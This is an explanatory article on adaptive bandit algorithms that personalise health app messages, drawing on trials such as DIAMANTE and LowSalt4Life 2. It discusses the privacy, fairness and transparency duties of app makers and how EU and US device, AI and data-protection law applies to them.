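# Privacy, fairness and transparency duties for algorithms that personalise health messages

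## How learning algorithms choose health messages, and what their makers owe users

Many health apps send their users short messages, such as a reminder to walk, a prompt to do a breathing exercise, or a tip about salt as they enter a restaurant. In the simplest apps, a designer sets the schedule and everyone receives the same messages. Other apps use an adaptive algorithm, a program that changes how it picks messages based on how people respond. It uses sensor data, which a phone or wearable collects passively (location, movement, heart rate), and a record of what each person did after earlier messages.

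The companies, clinics and researchers who build and run these apps have a duty to protect users' data, treat users fairly, and tell them how the app chooses its messages. Some of these duties are legal and others are ethical. What each one requires in practice depends on how the algorithm works.

### The parts of a just-in-time adaptive intervention

A just-in-time adaptive intervention (JITAI) is a health programme that repeatedly decides, based on a person's current state, whether and how to offer support. *Missing data in microrandomized trials* divides a JITAI into six parts and illustrates them with MARS, a study of people giving up smoking.

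| Part | What it is | In the MARS study |
|---|---|---|
| Decision point | A moment at which the app chooses whether to send a message and which one | Every two hours while the person is awake |
| State variables | The information about the person that the choice depends on | The stress level the person reports |
| Message options | Everything the app could do at that moment | Suggest a low-effort self-regulation strategy, suggest a more demanding one, or stay silent |
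| Decision rule | "If–then" statements that connect the state to an option | A rule connecting stress level to one of the three options |
| Near-term outcome | The short-term behaviour that the message should change | Use of a self-regulation strategy in the past hour |
| Long-term outcome | The final goal of the programme | Seven consecutive days without smoking by week 12 |

The algorithm can choose to send nothing because messages take attention, and people who receive too many stop reading them. It can learn quickly only from an outcome it can measure soon after each message, so it aims to improve the near-term outcome, and its designers have to assume that this will also improve the long-term one.

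A clinician can write the decision rule from experience, but to find out which rule works, researchers often run a micro-randomised trial, a design Klasnja, Hekler and colleagues developed in *Microrandomized trials* (2015) for improving JITAIs. An ordinary trial assigns each person to treatment or control once, whereas the software in a micro-randomised trial randomises each person again at every decision point. Each participant therefore supplies dozens of small experiments, which let researchers estimate both whether and when a message works.

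The trial of Drink Less, an app for adults at risk of hazardous drinking, followed 349 people for 30 days to find the best wording for an evening notification. The near-term outcome was whether the person opened the app between 8 and 9 p.m. The trial had 10,470 decision points, but the signal was still weak. According to *BFTS* (2026), which reuses the data to compare learning algorithms, people seldom opened the app, and the effect of a message probably depended on combinations of fixed traits, such as age, and changing ones, such as the number of days since download.

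A basic micro-randomised trial keeps the odds of sending each message constant, and researchers analyse the data at the end. An adaptive algorithm also randomises, but it changes the odds while people are still using the app.

### One cycle of a contextual bandit

A contextual bandit is the usual method for adjusting the odds of sending each message. It picks an action based on the current context and learns only from the result of that action. *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* (Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the most common kind of learning algorithm in trials of digital health programmes.

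At three in the afternoon, an imaginary walking app reads 1,900 steps from the phone's pedometer. The software turns this and other readings into a context: weekday, afternoon, dry weather, fewer steps than usual. For that context, the algorithm's current policy gives each option a probability, say 70% for message A, 20% for message B and 10% for silence. The software then picks an option at random according to these probabilities, in this case message A. The phone shows the message, and the person may or may not go for a walk. An hour later, the software converts the new step count into a reward, the measured result that the algorithm tries to increase. Here the reward is 1 if the person walked at least 500 steps and 0 otherwise. Finally, the software updates the policy by adding the context, message and reward to its records and recalculating the probabilities for next time.

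Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) give the general notation in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*. At decision time *t*, the algorithm observes a state *S*, uses a policy π (a rule that assigns probabilities to actions) to choose an action *A*, and receives a reward *R*. A contextual bandit looks for the action *a* that maximises E[*R* | *S* = *s*, *A* = *a*], the average reward of that action in that state.

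The algorithm never observes what B would have done that afternoon, so it can learn about B only by sending B at some other time. It also assumes that today's message has no effect on the person's state tomorrow. This assumption fails when people grow tired of notifications. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest giving the algorithm a small penalty for each message it sends. Other methods model delayed effects directly, but they typically need a lot of data.

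### A worked example of Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling is a bandit method that picks each action with the probability that it is the best one, given the data so far. Suppose the walking app has sent a person messages A and B ten times each, and the person walked after six of the A messages and three of the B messages. A looks better, but after only ten tries each, B could still be the more effective message.

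The method represents that doubt with a probability distribution for each message's true success rate. It starts from a flat prior, written Beta(1,1), which treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Each success adds one to the first number and each failure adds one to the second. Message A therefore has the distribution Beta(7,4), with a mean of 7/11, or about 0.64, and message B has Beta(4,8), with a mean of about 0.33. At the next decision point, the app draws one random value from each distribution and sends the message with the higher value. A's value is higher about 94% of the time, so the app sends B about 6% of the time.

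Sending B here is exploration, which means choosing an action that does not currently look best in order to learn about it. On current estimates, each B sent in place of an A loses about 0.3 of a success, so sending B 6% of the time loses roughly two successes per hundred messages. If the person walks after the next B, B's distribution becomes Beta(5,8) and its share of messages rises to about 10%. If the person does not walk, the distribution becomes Beta(4,9) and the share drops below 5%. With 60 successes in 100 for A and 30 in 100 for B, the app would almost never send B again.

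The algorithm therefore explores less as evidence builds up, which is sensible only if people stay the same, as standard bandits assume. Švihrová, Dei Rossi and colleagues (2025) observe in *Designing digital health interventions with causal inference and multi-armed bandits* that this assumption typically fails in programmes meant to change behaviour. One remedy they describe is to give recent observations more weight. Another is an exploration floor, a minimum probability with which the algorithm still tries every action. But designers cannot explore as freely with people as with a racing simulator. Gazi and colleagues note that a badly chosen action can harm someone, burden them, or lead them to delete the app, after which the algorithm learns nothing more from them.

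The twenty responses in the example could have come from one person or from twenty. If they came from one person, the 94% describes only that person, and every new user starts at 50–50 and receives near-random messages for a while. If they came from twenty people, the app is using pooled learning, which fits one model to all users' data. New users then start at 94 to 6 and benefit immediately from other users' responses, but a minority who respond differently may keep receiving the message that suits the majority. Many systems compromise by using partial pooling, in which each person starts with the group's probabilities and the system adjusts them as that person's own data accumulate.

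### DIAMANTE: texts that raised step counts

The DIAMANTE trial tested Thompson sampling on people whom digital health research has mostly overlooked. Researchers recruited 195 adults with diabetes and symptoms of depression and analysed 168 of them (Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues, 2024, *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning*). They had planned for 276, but the pandemic interrupted recruitment. Sixty-three of those analysed came from public clinics in San Francisco whose patients mostly have Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. The other 105 came through online advertisements. Forty of the 168 preferred Spanish.

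The trial ran for 24 weeks and had three arms. People in the control arm received only a weekly question about their mood. The random arm also received daily texts, for which the system randomly selected feedback on the previous day's steps and a motivational message. Either could be left out on a given day. In the adaptive arm, an algorithm chose each morning from the same categories of message and four times of day. It used previous step counts, the messages already sent, and personal characteristics such as age, gender and depression score at enrolment.

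Step counts rose in all three arms, but most in the adaptive arm. According to the statistical model, people in that arm were walking 606 more steps a day at the end of the 24 weeks than at the start, a 19% gain on a baseline of about 3,200. The gain was 136 steps (3.9%) in the control arm and 59 steps (1.6%) in the random arm.

Personalisation may not account for all of this improvement. The algorithm sent more messages as well as different ones, leaving out the motivational text 9% of the time, against 24% in the random arm. Volume alone is unlikely to explain the result, because the random arm received far more texts than the control arm and improved no faster. The adaptive arm's low start is harder to rule out. It averaged 2,277 steps on the first day, against about 3,500 and 3,700 in the other two arms, so part of its steeper climb may be catching up, although the starting levels did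 not differ significantly in the model. The result also covers only people whose phones delivered usable data, as the researchers excluded 27 of the 195 participants because they had not installed the app, had deleted it at once, or had sent too few or faulty step counts.

Clinic patients gained the most, 30.6% in the adaptive arm compared with 12.2% for people recruited online. Among the online recruits, the three arms did not differ significantly in how fast they improved, so the evidence that the algorithm worked better than random messages comes mainly from the clinic group.

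### LowSalt4Life 2: a reward that stands in for the goal

Phones can count steps, so DIAMANTE's algorithm could learn directly from the behaviour the trial was meant to change. LowSalt4Life 2, a University of Michigan trial for adults with high blood pressure, had no equivalent measure because phones cannot measure salt intake. It compared an app that helps people find low-salt food with the same app plus a just-in-time adaptive intervention (JITAI), with 200 people in each arm. The decision point occurs when the phone's location shows that the person has arrived at a grocery shop or restaurant. The software then also reads the time of day and of the week, the weather, the person's current situation as classified by the phone (such as shopping or socialising), and whether the person has opened the app in the past week.

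For the first two months, each arrival had an 80% chance of triggering a notification. The researchers then randomised the JITAI group again. Half kept the 80% probability, while for the other half a Thompson sampling algorithm set the probability according to context. The team updated the algorithm for each participant two and four months after enrolment, and capped the probability at 95% so that the algorithm would keep exploring. Gonzalez and colleagues expected two to four arrivals a week, or about 16 to 32 per person by the first update, with perhaps three to six of them not triggering a notification. They used partial pooling because that is too little data to estimate how one person responds to receiving no notification in a specific context, such as a rainy weekend.

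The reward was 1 if the person opened the app within 30 minutes of arriving and 0 if not. Opening the app was a proxy for choosing food with less salt. The team considered asking people what they ate, but judged this too burdensome and the answers unreliable. They acknowledged that the proxy can become less accurate over time. Early on, someone who opens the app in a restaurant is probably looking for a low-salt dish. After some months, the same person may know what to order without opening it. The algorithm then records a 0 even though the programme has succeeded, and it may send fewer reminders than it should. The team accepted this because people were likely to be tired of notifications by then anyway.

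How much the app lowers salt intake is uncertain. *Effects of a Novel Contextual Just-In-Time Mobile App Intervention (LowSalt4Life)* (Dorsch, Cornellier and colleagues, 2020), the earlier pilot, found a greater reduction with the app over eight weeks by two measures, an estimate from spot urine samples and a food questionnaire. Full 24-hour urine collection, 24-hour diet recall and systolic blood pressure showed no significant difference. The larger trial will not settle whether the learning helps. Its registry entry, University of Michigan's *LowSalt4Life a mobile application to reduce sodium intake and blood pressure*, places the main outcomes in the first two months, before the bandit starts, and the four months after that are exploratory.

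### What makers owe users, and why

Legislatures and regulators impose legal duties on particular classes of product in particular places, usually with penalties for breaking them. Ethical duties arise from what an app does to a person, so they apply wherever it runs. The US Food and Drug Administration does not regulate the vast majority of health apps (James, Krein and colleagues, 2026, *Patient and Clinician Attitudes Toward Mobile Health Apps*), but the maker of an app it does not regulate may still hold months of data on a user's movements. Participants in DIAMANTE had a university ethics board, a consent form in English or Spanish, and the right to stop the messages by replying "STOP". Someone who downloads a commercial app with the same algorithm has only the protections the law requires for that class of product and any the company chooses to add.

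*Creating a Basic Ethical Framework for Digital Lifestyle Interventions* (Dinklo, Schermer and colleagues, 2025) reviews sixteen articles on public health and digital health promotion. The resulting framework includes privacy, equity and transparency. The review excluded work on AI that had no direct link to lifestyle programmes, and it cites only one article on algorithmic bias. The framework is therefore best read as describing the duties that makers of any digital health tool have to its users, with the makers of tools that learn having further duties beyond it.

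**Control over one's information.** The duty to protect data rests on a person's claim to decide who knows what about them. This claim matters partly because a leaked record of smoking or depression can bring stigma or discrimination, and a company can exploit it for marketing. But even if nothing leaks, users who do not know what an app collects or where the data go have given up a power they used to have. For this reason, Nickel and co-authors, whom Dinklo and colleagues quote, hold that digital health programmes "often fail to be empowering in any plausible sense".

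Learning increases the need for data. A fixed reminder at 8 p.m. requires no data about the user, but a bandit needs the context at every decision point and the response afterwards, and each new context variable multiplies the situations it needs data on. In an example from Gonzalez and colleagues, a trial starts recruiting in summer, so the algorithm has no data for cold weather and the team has to borrow the probability for "cool". Teams are always tempted to collect more data, and for longer. Pooled learning also lets one person's responses influence the messages that strangers receive, a use most people don't have in mind when they sign up.

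Some users strongly object to location tracking. James and colleagues interviewed 28 people who had used the personalised LowSalt4Life app, and one 34-year-old man said that background location tracking would be "almost a deal breaker". The interviewees had all agreed to join a trial that relies on location data. People who found tracking unacceptable would not have joined, so the study probably understates the objection.

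A health programme distributes a benefit, but also burdens, such as interruptions and having to give up data. Dinklo and colleagues treat the fair sharing of both as a matter of distributive justice. They warn that digital tools can give the most help to people who are already well off, who tend to have newer phones and more practice using them. One view of fairness would direct effort to wherever it produces the most health in total, while another gives priority to the people who are worst off, even when they are harder to help. A designer who tells a bandit to maximise total reward has in effect adopted the first view, often without any discussion.

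A fixed reminder gives everyone the same message, so unequal benefit comes from differences in people's lives. A learning algorithm is designed to treat people differently. Two users of the walking app in the same situation may receive different texts because their histories differ or because of the random draw. DIAMANTE's algorithm also took age and gender into account. Different treatment is not unfair in itself, since personalising is meant to give people what works for them, and in DIAMANTE the poorer group gained more. But identical treatment can no longer serve as the test of fairness, so the maker has to look at who benefits and who loses out while the algorithm tries out messages.

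**Respect for a person's own judgement.** These messages are meant to change what people do, which is acceptable when the person shares the goal and can weigh the advice. Dinklo and colleagues therefore ask for consent free of manipulation and for programmes that support aims people have set for themselves. A reward signal does not distinguish manipulation from support. If a guilt-inducing text gets more people to open the app than an encouraging one, the algorithm will send it more often, and every opening will be logged as a success. When a user has asked for reminders to take a walk, the stakes are low and a short explanation may be enough. The stakes are higher when the user is depressed, or when the algorithm's reward is something the user never chose. People use LowSalt4Life 2 to eat less salt, but its algorithm chooses prompts that get them to open the app, and they need to know that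 to judge the prompts properly.

Explanations also go out of date as an algorithm learns. During the first two months of LowSalt4Life 2, the team could have told participants, accurately, that the app would notify them on about four arrivals out of five and that chance alone decided which. That stopped being true for participants who moved to the personalised version, where the probability depended on the weather, the hour, their recent use of the app, and how they and other participants had responded so far. The rule changed again two months later. If an app updated its rule every night, a description of it would be out of date by morning, so a single explanation at sign-up cannot fulfil the duty to explain.

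## Deciding which laws apply to a product

Organisations whose apps run the same code can have very different legal duties. Suppose three organisations each build the walking app's bandit algorithm into a product.

| | Consumer walking app | Diabetes app | University trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Walk more and feel fitter | Lower blood sugar in adults with type 2 diabetes | Find out whether learned prompts get people with diabetes to walk more than random ones do |
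| Operator | A company, through an app store | A company under contract to a clinic, whose doctors prescribe the app | A research team with public funding |
| Data | Steps, time, weather | The same, plus readings from a glucose sensor | Steps, time, weather and a mood questionnaire |
| Use of the results | The company improves its app | The clinic adds them to the patient's record | The team publishes them |

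Which laws apply depends mostly on five things: what the maker claims about the app, who operates it, where its users are, whether it infers emotion, and whether it is research or a service. The maker's claims come first because several of the other answers depend on them.

### What the maker claims the app does

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, preventing, monitoring or treating a disease. Software for lifestyle and well-being is not a medical device. The classification depends almost entirely on this stated purpose rather than on how the software works, according to OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2019-11* (2026), a consultancy's summary of the official guidance. Regulators determine the purpose from the label, instructions and advertising, so a disclaimer in the terms of use will not exempt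 an app whose app-store page promises lower blood sugar. The official text, MDCG's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software* (2025), comes from a group of member-state representatives and is not legally binding.

By this test, the diabetes app is a device but the walking app is not. Devices are also sorted by risk class. Makers of most class I devices certify their own products, while devices in class IIa and above need approval from a notified body, an independent testing organisation designated by a national authority. Software belongs in class IIa or higher if it supplies information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment, or if it monitors bodily processes. An app that only encourages patients to walk is arguably class I. The diabetes app reads a glucose sensor and times its prompts to lower blood sugar, so it probably belongs in class IIa or higher.

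In the United States, Congress removed healthy-lifestyle software from the definition of a device in 2016, provided that the software is unrelated to diagnosing, treating or preventing a disease. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it applies this rule in *General Wellness* (2026), which replaced a 2019 version on 6 January. A maker may claim that its product improves fitness, sleep, weight or stress if the claim mentions no disease. It may also name a chronic disease, but only to say that a healthy habit "may help to reduce the risk of" the disease or "may help living well with" it, and only if the link is generally accepted in medicine. The walking app could therefore advertise that physical activity, as part of a healthy lifestyle, may help living well with type 2 diabetes, but not that the app treats diabetes.

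An app that promises only fitness is not a device, because Congress excluded such apps from the definition. If an app mentions diabetes in the permitted way, it may still be a device, but the FDA has chosen not to regulate it as one and could reverse that choice without new legislation.

The 2026 guidance also accepts wearables that estimate values such as blood pressure or heart rate variability, if the maker intends the readings only for wellness and they do not prompt clinical action. The law firm Covington warned in *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) that the new version introduces some ambiguities, at least one of which matters for health messages. The passage on products that report bodily measurements excludes any whose label refers to a specific disease, although other parts of the guidance allow such references. The exclusion probably applies only to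 measuring products, but the maker of a walking app that displays heart rate would be safer leaving diabetes out of its advertising.

The diabetes app claims to lower blood sugar in people who have the disease, so it is a device in the United States too. That does not always lead to FDA review. According to FDA's *Step 7*, part of an online guide for software makers, the agency does not intend to enforce device rules on software that coaches or prompts patients without giving specific treatment or treatment suggestions. The conditions covered include diabetes and high blood pressure, and the topics include exercise and salt intake. The FDA also lists nineteen kinds of software that it leaves alone, and some closely resemble a JITAI. One uses GPS to alert a person with an addiction who comes near a high-risk place. Another displays messages "at opportune times" to someone who wants to stop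 an addictive behaviour.

Software is subject to oversight again when it analyses an individual patient's data and gives a specific treatment instruction. A prompt to walk after lunch is coaching. An instruction to walk for twenty minutes because the sensor shows a high reading looks more like treatment, and an instruction to change an insulin dose certainly is. The boundary is harder to apply to a bandit algorithm, which analyses each patient's data even when it only chooses between two harmless texts. None of the nineteen examples mentions software that learns from people's responses.

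The glucose sensor probably brings the diabetes app under FDA oversight. According to the same FDA guide, software that connects to a medical device to analyse its data is a likely focus of oversight. If the maker dropped the sensor, chose prompts from step counts alone and stopped promising lower blood sugar, it would have a good case for avoiding that oversight.

The maker cannot rely on the separate exclusion for decision support software. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dated 29 January, replaced a version issued three weeks earlier. The exclusion covers software that advises health professionals and shows them enough of its reasoning to check the advice. Software that advises patients does not qualify. Sending the advice to the doctor instead would not make the software eligible, because repeated readings from a continuous glucose monitor count as a "pattern", and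 software that analyses patterns from medical sensors remains a device.

### Who operates the app

Device law concerns safety and performance. In the United States, a separate federal law, HIPAA (1996), governs the privacy of health data, and whether it applies depends on who holds the data. It binds health insurers, most healthcare providers, the clearinghouses that process their claims, and their "business associates", the companies that handle patient data for them.

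The company behind the walking app is none of these, so HIPAA does not apply to it, however sensitive its data. The maker of the diabetes app is a business associate because it handles patient data for a clinic under contract. If there were no contract and a doctor just recommended the app to a patient who then downloaded it, the maker would normally fall outside HIPAA, even if the patient later showed the doctor the results. In the university trial, HIPAA restricts what a hospital may give the researchers from its records. It might not cover step counts that participants' phones send straight to the researchers, because a university can limit HIPAA's reach to the departments that provide healthcare.

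The main federal regulator for products not covered by HIPAA is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, such as breaking a promise in a privacy policy. Its Health Breach Notification Rule requires many health apps to tell users when their data is breached. The FTC counts a company's own unauthorised sharing of data as a breach. It first enforced the rule in 2023, against GoodRx, a prescription discount service that had passed users' health information to advertising companies.

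Some states go further. Washington's My Health My Data Act protects health data that HIPAA does not cover, including health information that a company infers from other data, and it lets individuals sue. The walking company may therefore have more duties to a user in Seattle than to one in a state without such a law.

In the EU, the type of operator matters less for privacy because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers the company, the clinic and the university, though each may rely on different grounds for using the data. By contrast, the EU AI Act, the bloc's main law on artificial intelligence, places most duties on the provider, which develops a system or has someone develop it and puts it on the market under its own name. It places fewer duties on the deployer, which uses the system in its professional work. For the diabetes app, the company is the provider and the clinic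 is probably a deployer.

### Where the users are

The GDPR applies to a business outside the EU if it offers services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there. A walking app with users in Lyon does both. The AI Act covers systems that a provider places on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. It also covers some systems outside the EU whose output people use inside it.

The United Kingdom has its own version of the GDPR but no counterpart to the AI Act. It also has its own device regulations, and whether they apply to a product also depends on the maker's intended purpose. Northern Ireland follows EU device law, so a maker that sells a device across the whole of the UK has to check two sets of device rules.

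### The EU AI Act's two routes to high risk

The AI Act covers software that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as recommendations or decisions, and this includes bandit algorithms. An app that runs a clinician's fixed "if–then" schedule would normally fall outside the Act, because it only follows rules written by a person.

The Act imposes few duties for most AI systems. The heaviest duties, such as risk management, data quality checks, technical documentation and human oversight, apply to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of how it is used.

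An AI system is high-risk under the AI Act's product route if it is a product covered by one of the safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product. The Medical Device Regulation is on the list. If the diabetes app is in class IIa, it needs assessment by a notified body and is therefore high-risk. If it stayed in class I, with no outside assessment, it would not be high-risk by this route. The company's wording on its app-store page can therefore determine its duties under both the Regulation and the Act.

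*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, narrowed the meaning of "safety component". Software that serves only user assistance or convenience no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health. This matters when the bandit is a small part of a larger device, such as an insulin management system. The maker could argue that reminders to walk are user assistance, but exercise lowers blood sugar, so a badly timed prompt could endanger someone on insulin whose level is already low. The exclusion does not help a maker whose whole app is the device, because the app is then a product in its own right.

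Annex III lists uses that are high-risk in any product, in areas such as education, employment and biometrics. The list does not include sending health messages, but it does include emotion recognition and assessing people's risk to price life or health insurance. The insurance entry would matter if an insurer ran the walking app and used its data to set premiums. The Act exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, but never those that profile people. An algorithm that predicts each person's behaviour from their movements and past responses is profiling them, so a maker whose app falls under a listed use cannot rely on the exemption.

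The walking app is not high-risk under either route. It must still comply with the Act's bans, including the ban on manipulative techniques that cause significant harm.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, are not binding but give practical examples for both routes. The final version is planned for the end of 2026, according to *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026) in the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded.

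The high-risk duties do not apply yet because an amending regulation, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. The Official Journal dates the regulation 8 July. Summaries give different adoption dates, possibly because Parliament approved the text on 16 June and the Council, which represents the member states, approved it on 29 June.

| Date | AI Act rules that start to apply | Relevance to message apps |
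|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Most bans | No harmful manipulation, and no inferring of emotions at work or in education except for medical or safety reasons |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules | Includes a duty to tell people when they are exposed to emotion recognition |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses | Apps that infer emotion from biometric data |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for regulated products | Devices that need a notified body, such as the diabetes app |

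The European Union attributed the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. A system already on the market when the high-risk duties take effect for its type is exempt until its maker significantly changes the design. But if the system is intended for use by public authorities, they and their suppliers must comply by 2 August 2030.

### Whether the app infers emotion

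Many designers want to send a message when a person is stressed or low. An app that does this may count as an emotion recognition system under the AI Act, depending on what it infers and what data it uses. The Act defines such a system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data.

Under the AI Act, biometric data means personal data that results from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The GDPR's definition is narrower and covers such data only if they allow or confirm the person's unique identification. A heart-rate trace may therefore be biometric data under the AI Act even if it identifies nobody. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* reports that the Commission's draft guidelines also list unusual sources, such as the geometry of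 the veins in a hand.

Answers to a questionnaire are not biometric data. The university trial asks participants about their mood, as the smoking study MARS asked about stress, so its algorithm can use the answers without becoming an emotion recognition system. If the team estimated mood from smartwatch data instead, to spare participants the trouble of answering, the algorithm could be classified as an emotion recognition system, which would add legal duties.

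The inferred state also has to be an emotion or an intention. The Act's preamble lists sadness, anger and excitement as examples of emotions, and excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. It doesn't mention stress in either list. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on banned practices suggest that it would often count stress as an emotion, because under them the medical or safety exception does not cover general monitoring of stress levels at work. A company therefore risks breaking a ban already in force if it sells employers a version of the walking app that estimates staff stress from heart rate.

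Under the text of the Act, medical emotion recognition is high-risk, although some papers treat it as exempt. Article 5 bans AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons, but that exception applies only to the ban. The high-risk entry for emotion recognition in Annex III contains no medical exception, and the 2026 amendments changed neither provision. An annex that the European Union added in 2026 again lists emotion recognition among the biometric systems of Annex III. A clinic may use an app that infers sadness from heart rate and voice, but the app is high-risk.

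Such an app may be high-risk by both routes if it is also a device that needs assessment by a notified body. In that case, the provider follows the assessment procedure in device law. The amending regulation sets no separate date for systems that are high-risk by both routes, so the cautious course is to prepare for the earlier date, 2 December 2027.

### The pending reform of EU device law

The duties on the diabetes app may change before they take effect. In December 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying the Medical Device Regulation and the parallel regulation on diagnostic tests. The proposal would also move both laws from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I.

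The AI Act's requirements do not apply directly to products in Section B. In July 2026 the European Union moved machinery to that section and told the Commission to have equivalent requirements in place by 2 August 2028, but it left medical devices in Section A. If medical devices were also moved, the AI in them could still be high-risk by the product route, but makers would look to device law for their duties, and the EU would have to write equivalent requirements into that law.

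The European Parliament's health committee has largely kept the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The full Parliament was due to vote in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). The member states have taken their own position, and they and the Parliament still have to agree on one text. Until they do, the maker of the diabetes app should plan for the full AI Act duties in August 2028.

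Even if the reform fails, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where device law already protects people at least as well as a given AI Act duty does, and it may limit that duty accordingly.

A looser device law could also shrink the high-risk class. In *Medizinprodukte*, the German testing association TÜV-Verband welcomes progress on the reform but warns that the member states' version would create safety gaps by reducing independent checks. Its members have an interest in the outcome because they carry out such checks for a living. The warning still matters for AI because the product route applies only where the law requires an outside assessment. Any type of software that no longer needed one would also leave the high-risk class.

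### Whether it is research or a service

If a university and a company that promotes walking both randomise the phone messages they send every afternoon, only the university is likely to need an ethics committee's approval, even though recipients may have an identical experience.

The Common Rule governs research on human subjects conducted or funded by most US federal agencies. It defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. Before all but the lowest-risk studies can begin, an institutional review board (an ethics committee) must weigh the risks and check the consent procedure. FDA rules require similar review for clinical studies of devices, regardless of who funds them. The university trial has public funding and will publish its findings, so it needs this review.

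The walking company is spending its own money to improve its own app, so no federal rule requires a review board to look at the messages first, even though the company uses a bandit algorithm to experiment on every user every day. Facebook used the same freedom for a week in January 2012, when it changed the share of positive and negative posts that about 689,000 users saw to find out whether the mood of their own posts would change. Cornell University, where two of the study's three authors had worked, decided that its board did not need to review the study because Facebook had run the experiment itself. State law can close part of this gap. Maryland requires all research on human subjects in the state to follow the federal rules, whoever funds it, although a company can still argue that improving a product is not research.

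In the EU, a study that tests a medical device on people, such as a trial of the diabetes app's effect on blood sugar, is a clinical investigation and needs review by an ethics committee. For a study of walking prompts with no medical purpose, national law and the university's own rules determine whether review is needed. In the UK, research that recruits patients through the National Health Service needs review by a research ethics committee. A company that compares two wellness messages on its customers generally doesn't need ethics review in the EU or the UK, but data protection law still applies.

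The AI Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research. The university trial could rely on this exemption if its algorithm exists only to answer the research question. A company testing a future product on patients could not, and the Act's separate exemption for development work does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The European Union has widened the scheme for such tests, which previously covered only Annex III systems, to include AI in medical devices.

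An app can also lose its research status without any change to the software. If the university keeps the app running for former participants, or licenses it to a company, the university is now offering a service and has to classify the app again.

### Too little regulation or too much

The walking app can reach millions of people without anyone outside the company checking whether it works or whom it harms. The FDA says that meeting its wellness policy does not show a product to be safe or effective. The agency also does not intend to check whether makers of such products report injuries, as medical device makers must. When it assesses risk, it looks mainly at physical hazards, asking whether the product pierces the skin, is implanted, or uses a technology such as a laser.

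Text messages pass that test easily, but an adaptive algorithm can do harm in other ways. Suppose a user of a weight-loss app exercises after every prompt. The algorithm records each workout as a success and sends more prompts. If the user has anorexia, each workout may make the illness worse. The maker doesn't claim that the app treats eating disorders, so the app remains a wellness product, and device law doesn't require the maker to look for such users.

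Basing the rules on claims also creates a poor incentive. A company that tests its app carefully and advertises an effect on diabetes takes on the duties of a device maker, while a competitor with no evidence can avoid those duties by advertising only fitness benefits. Regulators could address this by adding duties for the competitor or reducing them for the careful company, so people can use the problem to argue for either stricter or lighter rules.

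People who find the rules too burdensome have had some success with regulators and legislators. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) recounts that critics of the FDA's 2022 guidance on decision support, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that it added conditions with no basis in the statute and held back new products. The FDA has since replaced that guidance. It also relaxed its wellness policy after a dispute with WHOOP, a maker of fitness wristbands (Honigman, *FDA’s Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies*). A wristband that reports blood pressure can now count as a wellness product if the maker has validated the readings and makes no medical claims. In Europe, the AI Act has been a heavier burden than legislators expected, according to the recitals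 of the 2026 regulation.

Neither the European delay nor the American criticism shows that consumer message apps are overregulated. The delay came largely from missing standards, which is a reason to finish the standards rather than evidence that the duties are excessive. The criticism concerned tools for doctors, and most consumer message apps in the United States are regulated very little. The complaint is more convincing for the diabetes app, whose maker may be a small company that has to comply with device law, the AI Act and the GDPR to send texts about walking.

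Full device review for every walking app would be out of proportion to the risk most of them pose. A duty to look for users whom the messages harm would be much less burdensome, and it could apply to any app that learns from its users, whatever the maker claims in its advertising.

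## Choosing the data and obtaining permission

The walking app's bandit needs only the day, the hour, the weather and a step count. A phone and a smartwatch could supply far more, including location, heart rate, sleep and screen time, and the developers could add a daily question about mood. Any of these might improve the choice of message, but each would also reduce the user's privacy or require some effort from them. The developers therefore have to work out which inputs the app can do without.

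Companies should decide which data they need before they ask anyone for permission. The GDPR's principle of data minimisation limits a company to the data it needs for its purpose, even when people have agreed to hand over more. For example, a company that doesn't need a user's location shouldn't collect it, even if the user taps "accept" on a location request.

### Six steps for choosing inputs

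De Groot, Gadiraju and colleagues (2026) propose a six-step method for choosing data, Responsible Data Selection (ReDS), in *Responsible data selection method for algorithmic personalization of health apps*. Developers using ReDS first decide whether to collect the data at all, whereas most earlier tools, such as datasheets that record where a dataset came from, help them reflect on data they already hold.

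The team tried the method on Grow It!, a game-like app for people aged 12 to 25. Each day the app offered three challenges drawn from cognitive behavioural therapy. Users practised the same way of coping in all three (acceptance, distraction, problem-solving or social support). The app also sent them five short questionnaires a day about thoughts, behaviour and emotions.

| Step | What the team did for Grow It! |
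|---|---|
| 1. State what to personalise, and why | Choose each day's type of challenge so that people complete more challenges and practise all four types |
| 2. List inputs that might help | Mood, and whether the person completed yesterday's challenge |
| 3. Identify ethical and legal risks | Mood is intimate, questions about it can upset people, and an operator who sees lasting low mood ought to respond |
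| 4. Look for less risky alternatives | Tiredness, which the questionnaires already asked about |
| 5. Measure how much each input helps | Compare simulated policies with random choice |
| 6. Weigh usefulness against risk | Use yesterday's completion, possibly with tiredness, and leave mood out |

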